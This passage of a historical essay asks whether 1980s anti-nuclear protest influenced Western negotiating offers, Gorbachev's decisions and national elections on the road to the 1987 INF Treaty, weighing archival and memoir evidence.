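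By January 1983 the British wanted Washington to change its negotiating position, because support for deployment looked vulnerable at home and some West German Social Democrats wanted to postpone the missiles for a year. A more credible offer might head off a delay. Barton finds that the British had not concluded that Moscow was ready to bargain. In February Francis Pym, by then foreign secretary, told Vice President Bush that the moment for a change might be close. Burt's report to Shultz made Pym sound harsher, attributing to him the view that the zero option had "outrun its political usefulness". Kohl, who had succeeded Schmidt, wanted any change to wait until after the March election.

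On 23 March Reagan wrote to Thatcher that the United States was prepared to negotiate an interim agreement, a change Weinberger had opposed. The same day, in a heated meeting with a defence official from London, Perle accused the British of mobilizing European opinion against the administration. Barton thinks Perle exaggerated, since the Foreign Office had discouraged the allies from lobbying together. But British officials had been helping the State Department make its case for six months, and Perle's anger suggests he believed the pressure had worked.

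The new position was more flexible but further from what the protesters wanted. NATO would have deployed no missiles if Moscow had accepted the zero option, but it would still have deployed some under an interim agreement, as Quinlan's reasoning required.

None of these offers led NATO to pause its preparations for deployment. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Presentation of Defence Nuclear Policies* (1982) records that British ministers met in November 1982 to discuss how to widen public support for cruise missiles and for Trident, Britain's planned new submarine missile. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, weeks after the biggest demonstrations. The Soviet Union then walked out of the talks, which did not resume until 1985.

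If the offers were meant to quiet protest, they failed, at least before deployment, though membership in protest groups fell later. The British and West German governments kept supporting the missiles, which may have been the officials' main aim.

### How the offer bound the governments that made it

In September 1981 David Gillmore, a British Foreign Office official, warned the allies against the zero option. He feared that "the public posture began to dictate the negotiating position". Thatcher shared his doubts. The day before Reagan's speech, she told officials it would be a mistake to raise public hopes that were bound to be disappointed.

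Thatcher then supported the offer anyway, because she wanted the Americans to keep British nuclear weapons out of the talks. "I warmly welcome the President's offer," she told Parliament (Hansard, 1981). Six days later she saw Weinberger in Washington, and the catalogue entry for *Weinberger note of meeting with MT* quotes him as finding her "absolutely delighted" with the zero option. Private papers can be as misleading as speeches when one government is trying to please another. In her memoirs she admitted going along "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept".

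Gorbachev's abolition plan of January 1986 included eliminating U.S. and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Thatcher's government urged Washington to prefer an interim agreement that kept some of them there, but she gave up on this after the Reykjavik summit. By October she had recognized that Britain must accept zero "in the light of previous public statements" if Moscow did. Shultz's fear of "political dynamite" in 1987 shows that the zero offer constrained Washington too.

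The zero offer was hard to abandon because it was so simple. Voters could see whether a government had refused zero much more easily than they could judge whether it had bargained in good faith over equal ceilings. Governments had also told voters for years that they were deploying the missiles only because Moscow would not give up its own. Once Moscow agreed to do so, that became an argument for removing them. The more officials had used the offer to win over moderates, the more politically damaging it would be to take it back.

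The Reagan administration still had some room to retreat from its public promise. In February 1986 allied and Japanese objections persuaded Reagan to reject a deal that removed the missiles only from Europe and to insist on removing them from Asia too. In September 1987 Weinberger argued for keeping some medium-range missiles without nuclear warheads, and Reagan overruled him, according to the National Security Archive. A president who disliked the treaty could have used this argument or a similar one, so the public promise probably worked as well as it did because Reagan wanted to keep it.

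The treaty shows that the offer was workable once Soviet policy changed, but it cannot show what Perle or Weinberger hoped for in 1981. Reagan's admirers nevertheless treat it as proof that the offer was sincere. The editors who introduce the text of his speech, *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons* (1981), write that those who had dismissed it as propaganda were wrong.

### Did the administration ever waver?

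The historian Luke Griffith thinks Stephanie Freeman gives activists too much credit for such results. In his review of her book *Dreams for a Decade*, Griffith (2025) argues that the U.S. administration "never wavered" from zero, ignored the Freeze's call to halt the production and deployment of new weapons, and stationed hundreds of missiles in Europe, which it then traded for the Soviet ones.

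The March 1983 offer counts against the first objection. Reagan agreed to accept some SS-20s if the United States could deploy equal numbers, which he had refused to do in 1981, and he revised the terms several times that year. Griffith could answer that zero remained the declared goal. In September 1983, after meeting Reagan, Thatcher still spoke of deploying the missiles only if the talks failed to reach the zero option, according to a transcript from the Reagan Library. Barton agrees that zero was still "ostensibly" the aim but thinks each revision made it more remote. The administration kept its goal but changed its negotiating position, largely because allied governments feared losing public support, and that is enough to support Freeman's claim that activists affected policy.

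Griffith is right that the administration rejected the Freeze's programme. A mutual halt would have left the SS-20s in place and NATO with no new missiles, and Reagan never offered that. But the Freeze is the wrong movement to judge by here, because European protesters led the campaign against the Euromissiles. The 1987 treaty matched their slogan, "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20", almost exactly. "Ignored" is also too strong a word for how the administration treated the Freeze, since Barton lists the freeze resolutions in Congress among the pressures that had weakened Perle's side by the autumn of 1982.

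The third and most serious objection is that the treaty may have depended on the missile deployment the protesters were trying to block. The October 1981 memo had predicted that Moscow would never scrap real missiles for "paper airplanes". Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had "removed a pistol held to our head", a line that *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) quotes to show how much he feared the Pershing IIs. *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, an American oral history organization, also credits the treaty largely to NATO's unity.

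Deployment cannot fully explain the trade, because Andropov and Chernenko faced the same missiles and did not trade for them. Nor does it explain why the two sides agreed on zero. Without the public promise of 1981, Washington could have asked for equal numbers, as its own diplomats and most allied governments preferred. Protest may therefore have helped set the terms of the trade, even though the protesters' failure to stop deployment in 1983 made it possible.

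### Telling a concession from a tactic

Officials can want both an agreement and a quieter public, so their motives alone do not show whether an offer was a concession or a tactic. It is more useful to ask of each offer whether the government gave up something it had wanted to keep, whether it was prepared for the other side to accept, and whether it delayed the weapon while it waited for an answer.

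| Offer | What the government gave up | Prepared for a yes? | Did deployment slow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's offer of talks, 1979 | Little; talks might reduce the number of missiles | To a smaller force, yes; to none, the allies disagreed | No |
| American agreement to start talks in 1981 | Its wish to finish reviewing policy first | Yes; the talks opened on 30 November | No |
| Zero option, November 1981 | All 572 planned missiles, if Moscow agreed | Reagan probably; Thatcher and some American officials, no | No |
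| Walk in the woods, July 1982 | The Pershing IIs | Nitze was; the White House was not | No |
| Interim offer, March 1983 | Its insistence on removing every SS-20 | Yes, to equal numbers | No |

The agreement to start talks and the interim offer are the clearest concessions. Washington disliked both and made them under pressure from allies who feared public opposition, but it could have tolerated Soviet acceptance. They were also tactical, because the officials who argued for them wanted to save the deployment. Nitze's formula would have been a larger concession because it gave up a weapon, but he proposed it without his government's authority.

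Reagan's zero option of 1981 was a concession only on paper. He promised to cancel every planned missile when he had good reason to think he would not have to, and he gave his negotiator nothing else to offer. In 1987 the same promise required NATO to give up weapons that it had already deployed and that the British government still wanted to keep.

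## Did Western protest influence Soviet leaders?

NATO had to keep its promise of zero only because Moscow accepted it. Western protest could have influenced Moscow's decision in two ways. Soviet leaders could use the protest to try to stop the new missiles or embarrass Washington while giving up little themselves. They could also learn from the people behind it, who offered technical ideas and some reassurance that the West would not exploit Soviet restraint.

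The same act can involve both using protest and learning from it, since a leader who courts foreign protesters may come to share their views. But a leader who only wants to use protest will probably make offers that sound generous but give up little. A leader who has learned from it is more likely to give up things his own generals want to keep, and to persist when Washington does not respond.

### Hoping for a free victory

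Soviet leaders gave little thought to politics when they approved the SS-20 missile. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, a Central Committee official who dealt with the arms industry said that the party secretaries for defence and the defence minister made the decision alone, under heavy pressure from design bureaus and factories. After NATO responded in 1979, Soviet leaders could trade the missiles away or wait. Waiting looked more attractive once the demonstrations began, because if West European parliaments refused the American missiles, the Soviet Union would keep its own without conceding anything.

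The evidence that Soviet leaders hoped Western protest would stop NATO's new missiles comes mostly from what they offered. Andropov's proposal of December 1982 would have let the Soviet Union keep some SS-20s in Europe while NATO deployed none of its new missiles, which was close to what the marchers wanted from their own governments. By the end of May 1983, he was also preparing for the deployment to go ahead. In a Politburo record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he asks his colleagues to suggest how the government should announce its response.

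If Andropov did expect Western voters to cancel the missiles, protest made an agreement harder to reach in those years, because it gave him a reason not to make concessions. A March 1987 newspaper comment in Papers Past made a similar point, praising Europe for not giving in to anti-nuclear campaigners. This is a serious objection to crediting the marches of 1981–83 with the treaty, but it applies only for as long as Soviet leaders thought they could stop the missiles without a treaty, which was no longer possible once the missiles had arrived.

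### Money and front groups

The Soviet Union also paid for some of the protest. The World Peace Council, an international body founded in 1950, depended on Soviet money and followed Soviet policy. East Germany secretly financed the small West German Communist Party, whose members helped promote the Krefeld Appeal of November 1980. This petition asked Bonn to withdraw its consent to the American missiles but made no similar demand about the Soviet SS-20s. Its organizers claimed several million signatures.

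Few of the petition's signers were communists, and Soviet funding for it does not show that Moscow ran the movement. The FBI reached the same conclusion about the Freeze. The funding also does not show that protest influenced Soviet leaders, because a government that pays for a petition already knows what demands it wants the petition to include.

The independent groups had their own reasons to keep their distance from Moscow. European Nuclear Disarmament's 1980 appeal blamed both blocs, asked Moscow to stop producing SS-20s, and warned supporters not to let statesmen in either bloc manipulate them. Its leaders sought out dissidents in Eastern Europe, and the head of the official Soviet Peace Committee accused them of trying to split the movement. The Wilson Center's document reader on the Euromissiles collects texts by activists on both sides of the Iron Curtain.

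The Soviet government did not want independent protest at home. When a few Muscovites formed their own group in 1982 to build trust between the superpowers, the authorities harassed them and put the founder, Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital. Activists had already demonstrated in communist countries during the years of the Aldermaston marches, "with or without permission", as Wittner puts it.

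Gorbachev kept using propaganda to influence public opinion abroad. According to an October 1986 Politburo record from the National Security Archive, he said that the Reykjavik summit must be "a new beginning for our propaganda" and should win over the public in foreign countries, and that pacifism must not penetrate the Soviet armed forces. At another session soon after the summit, he told his colleagues that they could expect nothing constructive from Washington and had to "score propaganda points".

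### Scientists and doctors

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for the second kind of influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which follows contacts between Western activists and Soviet insiders from Khrushchev's time to the first years after the Soviet collapse. Most of these activists were scientists and physicians, and few were known for joining marches. They met their Soviet contacts at the Pugwash conferences and through International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War.

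Evangelista's argument depends on how the Soviet state worked. Few people could get an idea to the top, but a general secretary who accepted one could impose it on everyone else. Activists in the United States could get a hearing much more easily but found it much harder to change policy, because Congress, the Pentagon and the White House could each obstruct the others. A few well-placed scientists might therefore have had more influence on policy in Moscow than mass protests had in Washington.

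Evgeny Chazov, the Soviet co-chairman of the physicians' movement, had access to the Kremlin's leaders as a deputy health minister responsible for their care, but that position required political loyalty. In 1973 he had signed a letter denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, and he would not have been treating the Politburo if he had defended Sakharov instead. Reporters asked him about the letter when the movement won its prize, and Chronicles, a conservative American magazine, described the furore.

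Evangelista's argument also depends on a receptive leader. In 1961 Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged Khrushchev to keep the test moratorium. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) reports that Khrushchev said tests were needed to show the United States it could not intimidate the Soviet Union. Gorbachev later accepted similar advice.

In November 1983, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the president of the Federation of American Scientists, began discussions with a group of Soviet scientists led by Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. They learned after March 1985 that Velikhov's group had been advising Gorbachev. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), von Hippel recalls that the freeze movement had reassured the people around Gorbachev. The size of the campaign was evidence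 that many Americans did not want the war that Soviet leaders feared.

Much of this history comes from people who took part in it. Metta Spencer, a Canadian peace activist and sociologist, collected about 200 interviews for a book on how the peace movement influenced Soviet policy. She began a 1994 interview with Bernard Lown, Chazov's American co-chairman, by saying it was terrible to let people believe that the American build-up had ended the Cold War. Lown replied, "You have a very sympathetic audience here" (Spencer, in *Lown, Bernard*). An interview that starts this way is more likely to turn up links between the movement and Soviet policy than evidence that Soviet leaders were indifferent to it. Herbert Abrams, who dismissed the claims for Reagan's hard line as conservative mythology in his review of Evangelista's book (Abrams (2001), in *Unarmed Forces*), had helped found the physicians'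 movement.

The historian Vladislav Zubok, a more detached source, confirms much of this. His *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* describes analysts in Moscow who began in 1982 and 1983 to write about "new thinking" in the nuclear age, when the freeze movement among Western scientists was at its height. The Soviet authorities set up a committee to expand contacts with freeze activists. They meant to control these contacts, but ideas came back through them. Gorbachev had also read about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the earth. American scientists such as Carl Sagan used this theory to argue against the arms race.

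But Zubok thinks that Gorbachev's personality and his plans for reform mattered at least as much as any outside influence. He also names a second set of teachers, foreign and mostly Western statesmen such as Thatcher, Shultz and Reagan. In July 1986 the French president, François Mitterrand, urged Gorbachev not to regard American politics as fixed, and former president Nixon told him that Reagan was no longer among those who wanted the Soviet system to collapse. If Gorbachev needed reassurance, he got it from politicians as well as activists.

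### Eighteen months without a test

Evangelista's best example is the Soviet nuclear test moratorium that began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. In a passage that Zubok quotes, Evangelista credits the transnational disarmament movement for the idea of the moratorium and "especially for its continuation" after the United States refused to join.

The weaker part of the claim is that Gorbachev got the idea of halting nuclear tests from American campaigners. Campaigners had demanded an end to testing since the 1950s, and the Freeze had included this in its programme, but Khrushchev had announced a Soviet halt in 1958, so Gorbachev did not need an American to suggest one.

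Keeping the Soviet pause in testing going was harder. The Reagan administration wanted to develop new types of weapons and kept testing. Its officials suggested that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and didn't immediately need more, and that it might be cheating with small explosions at its main site in Kazakhstan. Von Hippel points out that the accusation could only concern Kazakhstan, because instruments in Norway were already monitoring the other Soviet site, in the Arctic.

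Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international organization of legislators, commissioned the American seismologist Charles Archambeau to work out how the superpowers could verify a halt to nuclear testing. He proposed clusters of seismic stations around the test sites, according to an article published by the American Institute of Physics. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let a foreign group set up such stations on its territory. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) calls this an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy.

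By 1986 Velikhov was in Kazakhstan with Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* includes a photograph of the two men. In the 1963 test ban talks, the Soviet government had rejected an American demand for up to five inspections a year, but Gorbachev's government let private American citizens install instruments near its main test site while the United States was still testing.

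Propaganda was part of the motive. Zubok writes that Gorbachev's advisers used their contacts to win support among Western "freeze" audiences for extending the moratorium, and that this was probably partly manipulative. In July 1986 about 120 scientists attended a Moscow forum against nuclear tests. *A 'New Way of Thinking' in the Soviet Union* (Fawcett, Forer and colleagues, 1986) reported that Western visitors were coming home "ebullient about the new mood", but also that some Soviet scholars had gained nothing from it.

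The moratorium was still more than a gesture. A halt of a few months after a completed test series would have been a small sacrifice, as Reagan's officials said, but the Soviet weapons laboratories had to wait a year and a half. Someone in Moscow may have worried about the effects of the delay. In February 1987 the KGB recorded a conversation in which von Hippel said that Soviet designers were about five years behind the Americans in making warheads lighter. Someone, perhaps Gorbachev himself, underlined the remark in Gorbachev's copy. The moratorium ended that month, with Washington still refusing to join.

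Evangelista's claim is therefore fairly well supported for the monitoring stations, which Western scientists helped to design and install, and which answered the charge of cheating. It is less certain that Gorbachev would have resumed testing sooner without the stations. He had his own reasons to extend the moratorium, since each extension embarrassed Reagan. The campaigners' clearest success came later, in the United States. According to von Hippel, the moratorium impressed the Democrats in Congress, who forced the Bush administration to stop American tests in 1992.

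### Who advised Gorbachev to untie the package

Since Reykjavik, Gorbachev had refused to sign an agreement on the Euromissiles unless it came with one on strategic weapons and limits on SDI. Several people had recommended dropping this condition, and on 26 February 1987 the Politburo agreed to do so. Gorbachev announced the change two days later, and the INF Treaty followed within ten months.

One was Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently allowed to return from internal exile. On 11 February, in Sakharov's Moscow flat, Stone suggested that he urge Gorbachev to ignore SDI and take the arms reductions. Sakharov said he had been thinking along the same lines. He made the argument publicly at a forum "for a nuclear-free world" on 14–16 February. Some Soviet strategists there attacked him for it, and von Hippel reported the argument to Gorbachev in the Kremlin. Sakharov repeated his objection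 to the package in an article that year, *Of Arms and Reforms*.

Gorbachev's book *Perestroika*, published later in 1987, supports the scientists' account. He wrote that the forum made a great impression on him and that he discussed it with the Politburo before they decided to "untie the Reykjavik package". But he was writing for Western readers, and it suited him to say that he had listened to foreign guests, who included Yoko Ono and Norman Mailer as well as physicists (Los Angeles Times (1987)).

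The historian Frances FitzGerald credits Sakharov's speech with ending Soviet attachment to the package. Savranskaya and Blanton argue from Gorbachev's internal papers that the credit belongs to others, above all Alexander Yakovlev, who wrote him an impassioned memo on 25 February. Accounts of the memo's argument differ. Von Hippel says it rests mainly on an analysis of European and American public opinion, while Savranskaya and Blanton stress American politics. In their account, the memo argued that the Republican right was strong and an election was coming, so if Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons while Reagan was in office, he had to sign one on the Euromissiles first.

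An earlier National Security Archive guide (2005) describes what appears to be the same memo but dates it to around December 1986. If that is right, Yakovlev recommended the change about two months before the forum, and Sakharov was supporting an argument already being made. If the later date is right, Yakovlev may have drawn on the forum.

It is more plausible that the scientists contributed earlier, by reducing Gorbachev's fear of SDI. While he was afraid of it, he could not separate the missiles from SDI. In March 1986 he asked the Politburo whether they should "just stop being afraid" of it, yet he later let the Reykjavik summit fail over it. Velikhov and the physicist Roald Sagdeev told him that the system would not work, or that the Soviet Union could defeat it for perhaps a tenth of the American cost. By early 1987 his fear had faded, which Savranskaya and Blanton attribute partly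 to the scientists and perhaps even more to the trust that had grown at the two summits.

### The page of 26 February

Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant, took notes on the Politburo discussion. Three of the remarks he recorded are relevant to the role of protest.

In the first passage, which Wittner quotes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Gorbachev says they should announce that they are untying the package, and adds: "This will be our response to the state of public opinion around the world." In the translation on the National Security Archive's website, he similarly calls the step a response to public opinion. The two versions are not independent evidence, because both come from Chernyaev's notes and Wittner took his from a collection that the same institute published in 1998. Gorbachev does not name marchers, scientists or any organization in either version. Wittner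 writes that Gorbachev acted on "the advice of antinuclear activists", but the notes do not say this, so the claim depends on the evidence about Sakharov and the forum.

Gorbachev's second remark, which Wittner's essay leaves out, is that the offer would offset anger at the renewed Soviet tests. This makes the offer look more like public relations, because Gorbachev was about to disappoint an audience he had courted for a year and a half and wanted to give it something instead. But the remark also shows that courting this audience affected his decisions. He had taught Western campaigners to judge him by his tests, much as NATO had taught voters to judge it by the zero option, and now he felt he had to make up for resuming them.

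His third remark is that removing the missiles would change nothing militarily. But he had elsewhere described the Pershing IIs as a gun to the Soviet Union's head, and if he believed that, removing them would change a great deal. He may have meant only that the country could spare its SS-20s. He also had reason to play down the concession, because he was speaking to colleagues whose generals regarded it as caving in to Reagan.

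Supporters of all three explanations can cite this page. Those who hold the movement thesis can combine the first and third remarks to argue that if the missiles made no military difference, Gorbachev was giving them up for the sake of opinion. The weakness of this argument is that "opinion" could include American voters, West European governments and newspaper readers who had never attended a march. By 1987, the large demonstrations were also more than three years in the past.

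If the strategic explanation is right, the first remark was only a way of presenting the decision. Moscow would give up missiles it could spare and get rid of the weapon it feared most, a trade any general secretary should want. But the military balance had not changed between October, when Gorbachev could have had a separate deal at Reykjavik, and February. Zubok thinks the summit would have ended well if Gorbachev had proposed one. Military interest explains why the deal was attractive, but not why Gorbachev waited four months.

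Supporters of the leadership explanation can point out that Andropov faced the same missiles as Gorbachev and far larger crowds, but did not try to satisfy Western opinion. No one in the Politburo seriously opposed Gorbachev. On this reading, protest could influence Moscow only after a leader who cared about it came to power. Evangelista's account of the Soviet state leads to the same conclusion.

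The page therefore supports a narrower claim than Wittner's. Gorbachev was thinking about foreign opinion when he untied the package, and that opinion probably influenced his timing and presentation. The page does not show whether the organized movement had formed that opinion, and the same question arises for Dulles in 1958.

Gorbachev's later testimony does not help much, because he changed it to suit his listeners. Scarry (2015), an activist's blog, reproduces his messages to the physicians' movement. In 1987 he told them that he took their activities into account in shaping foreign policy, and in 1993 that without them and similar initiatives the INF Treaty "would probably have been impossible". In an interview with The Moscow Times (2012), he attributed the same treaty to the Pershing IIs, which could reach Moscow in five minutes, and said that deploying the SS-20s had been a mistake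 because it let the Americans bring in the Pershings. Both reasons may be true, but a letter thanking the physicians is weak evidence of why the Soviet government gave up its missiles.

### What is still closed

The evidence relies heavily on one page because few other records are open, and those that have been published are excerpts. *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 26 February 1987 (Excerpt)* (1987), another excerpt from the same day's notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, is about withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and does not mention the missiles. Chernyaev was a reformer who admired Gorbachev, and he chose what to write down. The General Staff's archives are closed, and Zubok could not obtain the recommendations of the commission under Velikhov that studied missile defence.

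Full minutes for 23 and 26 February would show whether anyone else present mentioned the peace movement, and whether Gorbachev's remark about opinion was his main argument or an aside. A dated original of Yakovlev's memo would settle whether it came before the forum. Velikhov's own reports to Gorbachev matter most for Evangelista's case for influence through ideas. That case would be much stronger if the reports passed on specific proposals from American scientists and decisions followed within days or weeks.

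For the earlier years, historians need the assessments of Western protest that the party's international department and the KGB sent to Brezhnev and Andropov. These could show whether the two men expected the protesters to stop the missiles, and whether anyone advised them to refuse a compromise for that reason.

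## Did anti-nuclear platforms win or lose elections?

Gorbachev could respond to Western opinion without facing voters at home. Western leaders did have to face voters, and the movement thesis relies heavily on that fact. If governments gave way because they feared voters, anti-nuclear platforms should have won votes, or politicians should at least have believed they would. Election results can show whether the platforms won votes, but evidence of what politicians feared has to come from what they said and did before the vote.

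In five national elections of the 1980s, a major party offered to stop new missiles, freeze arsenals or keep nuclear weapons out of the country.

| Election | Anti-nuclear side | Main opponents | Government afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, March 1983 | Social Democrats 38.2%; Greens 5.6% | Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) 48.8%; Free Democrats 7.0% | Christian and Free Democrats |
| Britain, June 1983 | Labour 28% | Conservatives 44%; Liberal-SDP Alliance 26% | Conservatives |
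| New Zealand, July 1984 | Labour 43% | National 36% | Labour |
| United States, November 1984 | Walter Mondale 41% | Ronald Reagan 59% | Reagan |
| Netherlands, May 1986 | Labour 33% | Christian Democrats 35%; Liberals 17% | Christian Democrats and Liberals |

Only New Zealand's Labour party took office, but most of these voters had other things on their minds.

### Britain in 1983

In the 1983 general election, the British Labour Party promised to refuse American cruise missiles and to give up the country's nuclear weapons whether or not others did the same, a policy known as unilateralism. It came within 700,000 votes of finishing third, according to *1983 and All That* (Cowling, 2017).

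There is good evidence that Labour's anti-nuclear policy lost it votes. *British defence policy* (1987) reports that only 2 per cent of people questioned in 1979 said defence had affected their vote. In 1983 one poll ranked defence second to unemployment as an issue, and the Conservatives led Labour by 54 points on whether Britain should keep nuclear arms. Among voters thinking of leaving Labour, 42 per cent gave defence as their main reason. A Gallup poll had already found in 1980 that 61 per cent of Labour voters thought giving up nuclear weapons was a bad idea and 26 per cent a good one.

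Ipsos' *Cruise missiles* collects polls on basing the American missiles in Britain. In January 1983, 54 per cent of respondents were opposed and 36 per cent in favour. The two sides were almost level by May, a month before the election, and a majority was opposed again by late October, though the pollsters kept changing the question. *The nuclear weapons issue in the 1983 British general election*, a survey analysis, finds that Labour's perceived hostility to nuclear weapons lost it a considerable number of votes overall. It also suggests that Labour might have gained votes by stressing that Britain did not control the American weapons on its soil.

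CND blames Labour's defeat on the Social Democratic Party (SDP), which former Labour ministers founded in 1981 and which fought the election in alliance with the Liberals. Cowling's polling averages support this in part. During the campaign Labour fell from 34 to 26 per cent and the Alliance rose from 19 to 26, while the Conservatives hardly moved. But the effects of the split and the nuclear policy are hard to separate, because the SDP's founders left Labour partly over unilateralism, as well as over Europe and the rules for choosing Labour's leader. Labour was also 13 points behind the Conservatives before the campaign began.

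After the election Lord Brockway, a veteran campaigner, told Labour's conference that more people had voted to end Trident and cruise than had voted for Thatcher. Since Labour won only 28 per cent of the vote, he must have been counting Alliance voters too. But Davison (1983), in *CND [Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament] and Early General Election*, a paper for CND's council, had predicted that an Alliance government would stop Trident but probably keep cruise missiles.

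Political scientists disagree about how much Britain's victory over Argentina in the Falklands in June 1982 helped the Conservatives. *Government Popularity and the Falklands War* puts the gain at no more than three points for three months, because the government was already recovering as people became more hopeful about their own finances. Norpoth, in *Guns and Butter and Government Popularity in Britain*, estimates that the war still gave the Conservatives more than five points at the election a year later, and Clarke, Mishler and Whiteley (1990), in *Recapturing the Falklands*, also find a strong effect. Even if five points had moved from the Conservatives to Labour, Thatcher would have led by about six.

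Unilateralism therefore probably made a heavy defeat worse, but Labour would very likely have lost anyway, given the split and the state of the polls.

### West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand

The West German election of March 1983 was the closest any country came to a national vote on the Euromissiles. Kohl promised to deploy them if the talks failed, and *Election to the 10th German Bundestag*, the Bundeswahlleiterin's official record, gives his coalition 55.8 per cent of the vote. The Greens, who rejected the missiles outright, passed the 5 per cent threshold and entered the Bundestag for the first time.

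The Social Democrats' position was less clear. Schmidt, their former chancellor, had helped bring about NATO's decision, and their 1983 candidate, Hans-Jochen Vogel, did not promise to refuse the missiles. On a campaign poster reproduced in *SPD Poster for Bundestag Elections* (German History in Documents and Images), he asked for a mandate to do everything possible to make them unnecessary. According to the accompanying note, the recession kept the party from convincing enough voters that it could govern. *The economic factor*, an article in the American magazine Commonweal, also described missiles as a secondary issue in the campaign and new ones as unpopular with Germans whichever party they supported. Kohl won the majority he needed for deployment, but many of his voters probably chose him for other reasons.

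The Dutch government had put off its decision on cruise missiles because its majority was thin. After the 1982 election the Christian Democrats and Liberals held 81 of the 150 seats, and some Christian Democrats opposed the missiles. In November 1985 the prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, agreed to take 48 of them. In the election six months later, Labour, which opposed the missiles, gained five seats, but the Christian Democrats gained nine and the coalition again had 81. The Communists, who also opposed deployment, lost all their seats. Lubbers had asked voters to let him finish repairing the economy, so the result is weak evidence that they wanted the missiles, but it does show that a government could accept them and stay in power.

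The nuclear issue triggered New Zealand's 1984 election but probably did not decide it. In June, Marilyn Waring, an MP in the governing National party, said she would no longer support the government on nuclear questions. The prime minister, Robert Muldoon, who had a tiny majority, called an early election and lost to a Labour party that had promised to ban nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. Voters were also tired of Muldoon's wage and price controls, and a new free-market party took 12 per cent of the vote, much of it from National, whereas in Britain a new party had split the anti-nuclear side. The Labour government kept its promise and lost its alliance with the United States as a result.

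### The freeze on the ballot

Unusually, American voters could vote on a nuclear freeze separately from any candidate. *Calling to Halt* (Martin, 2011) describes how campaigners began in November 1980, when three state senate districts in western Massachusetts endorsed a freeze by three to two on the day the country elected Reagan. Two years later campaigners had the question on the ballot in nine states, and eight approved it. About 18 million Americans voted on a freeze that autumn, 60 per cent of them in favour.

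The closest of the eight victories was in California, by 52 to 48 per cent, after Reagan's officials toured the state and the actor Charlton Heston appeared in advertisements against the proposal. Supporters had made the text as inoffensive as they could. Harold Willens, the businessman who financed much of the campaign, insisted on adding verification and removing a call to move money from weapons to social programmes, which polls suggested would lose nearly 10 per cent of the vote, enough to defeat the proposal. The version that passed instructed the governor to write to the president.

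Martin credits freeze supporters with gaining 26 House votes in the 1982 midterm elections, which helped the resolution pass in 1983. But unemployment was above 10 per cent that autumn, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so support for the freeze accounts for only part of the gain.

Campaigners also raised money for candidates. Vivek Thangam's review of Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade* reports that one anti-nuclear group spent much of what it raised on overhead. None of its winning candidates had been in a particularly close race, which suggests that the money did not put them in office. The group might have had more effect by concentrating on a few marginal seats.

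In 1984 the Democrats nominated Mondale, who supported a nuclear freeze. Reagan won 49 of the 50 states, including all eight that had approved the freeze in 1982.

### Why majority support was worth so few votes

The same people could vote for a freeze in 1982 and for Reagan in 1984 because the referendums covered only the freeze. When choosing a president, voters also had to consider jobs, taxes and whether the candidate seemed competent, and by 1984 the economy was growing quickly.

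Support for the freeze was also conditional. In one poll that Martin cites, 72 per cent of Americans favoured a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed if a freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Leaders of the movement privately described their support as "a mile wide and an inch deep". Reagan could therefore say that he wanted to reduce nuclear weapons rather than freeze them, and still keep many voters who had supported the freeze.

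A platform's electoral value depends on how many people change their vote because of it. In a hypothetical electorate of 100 voters, 70 favour a nuclear freeze and 30 oppose it. If three voters on each side would switch parties over the issue, a candidate who supports the freeze gains nothing overall, even though most voters agree with the position. If opponents care more and more of them switch, the candidate loses votes. In Britain, unilateral nuclear disarmament was unpopular to begin with, so Labour had even less to gain from supporting it.

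### The fears of governments that won

Reagan won the 1984 election in a landslide, but his staff had not been confident beforehand. McFarlane saw the Freeze campaign as a partisan threat that could affect the election. Reagan's pollster, Wirthlin, saw a "huge vulnerability" in the public's fear of nuclear war, which worried other strategists too. According to Boston Review, they thought the slogan "peace through strength" was not giving Reagan the credibility they had hoped for. From June to early August 1984, they regarded Mondale as "within striking distance".

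Even a campaign that expects to win tries to reduce its candidate's weaknesses. On 24 September Reagan gave a conciliatory speech at the United Nations that did not criticize the Soviet Union. Four days later, after Mondale had attacked him for never meeting a Soviet leader, Reagan received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House in front of photographers. If gestures like these reassured voters, the landslide partly reflects Reagan's response to the issue and cannot show that the issue was harmless to him.

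But both gestures came after the weeks that had worried Wirthlin most, and neither required Reagan to give up a weapon or a negotiating position. Reagan also told Gromyko privately that he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. The remark could not win Reagan votes, which fits Lettow's view that he meant it.

Thatcher's government also worried that the missiles would lose it votes in the 1983 election. In *Pro-nuclear propaganda in 1983*, Johnson (2013) uses Cabinet papers to argue that this was why Thatcher brought the election forward from October to June and asked the Americans to delay the first missiles. Johnson is a long-standing campaigner against the missiles, and the Conservatives had reason enough to choose June because they had just done well in local elections and were far ahead in the polls. If Johnson is right about the delay, the government changed only the timing of the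 deployment.

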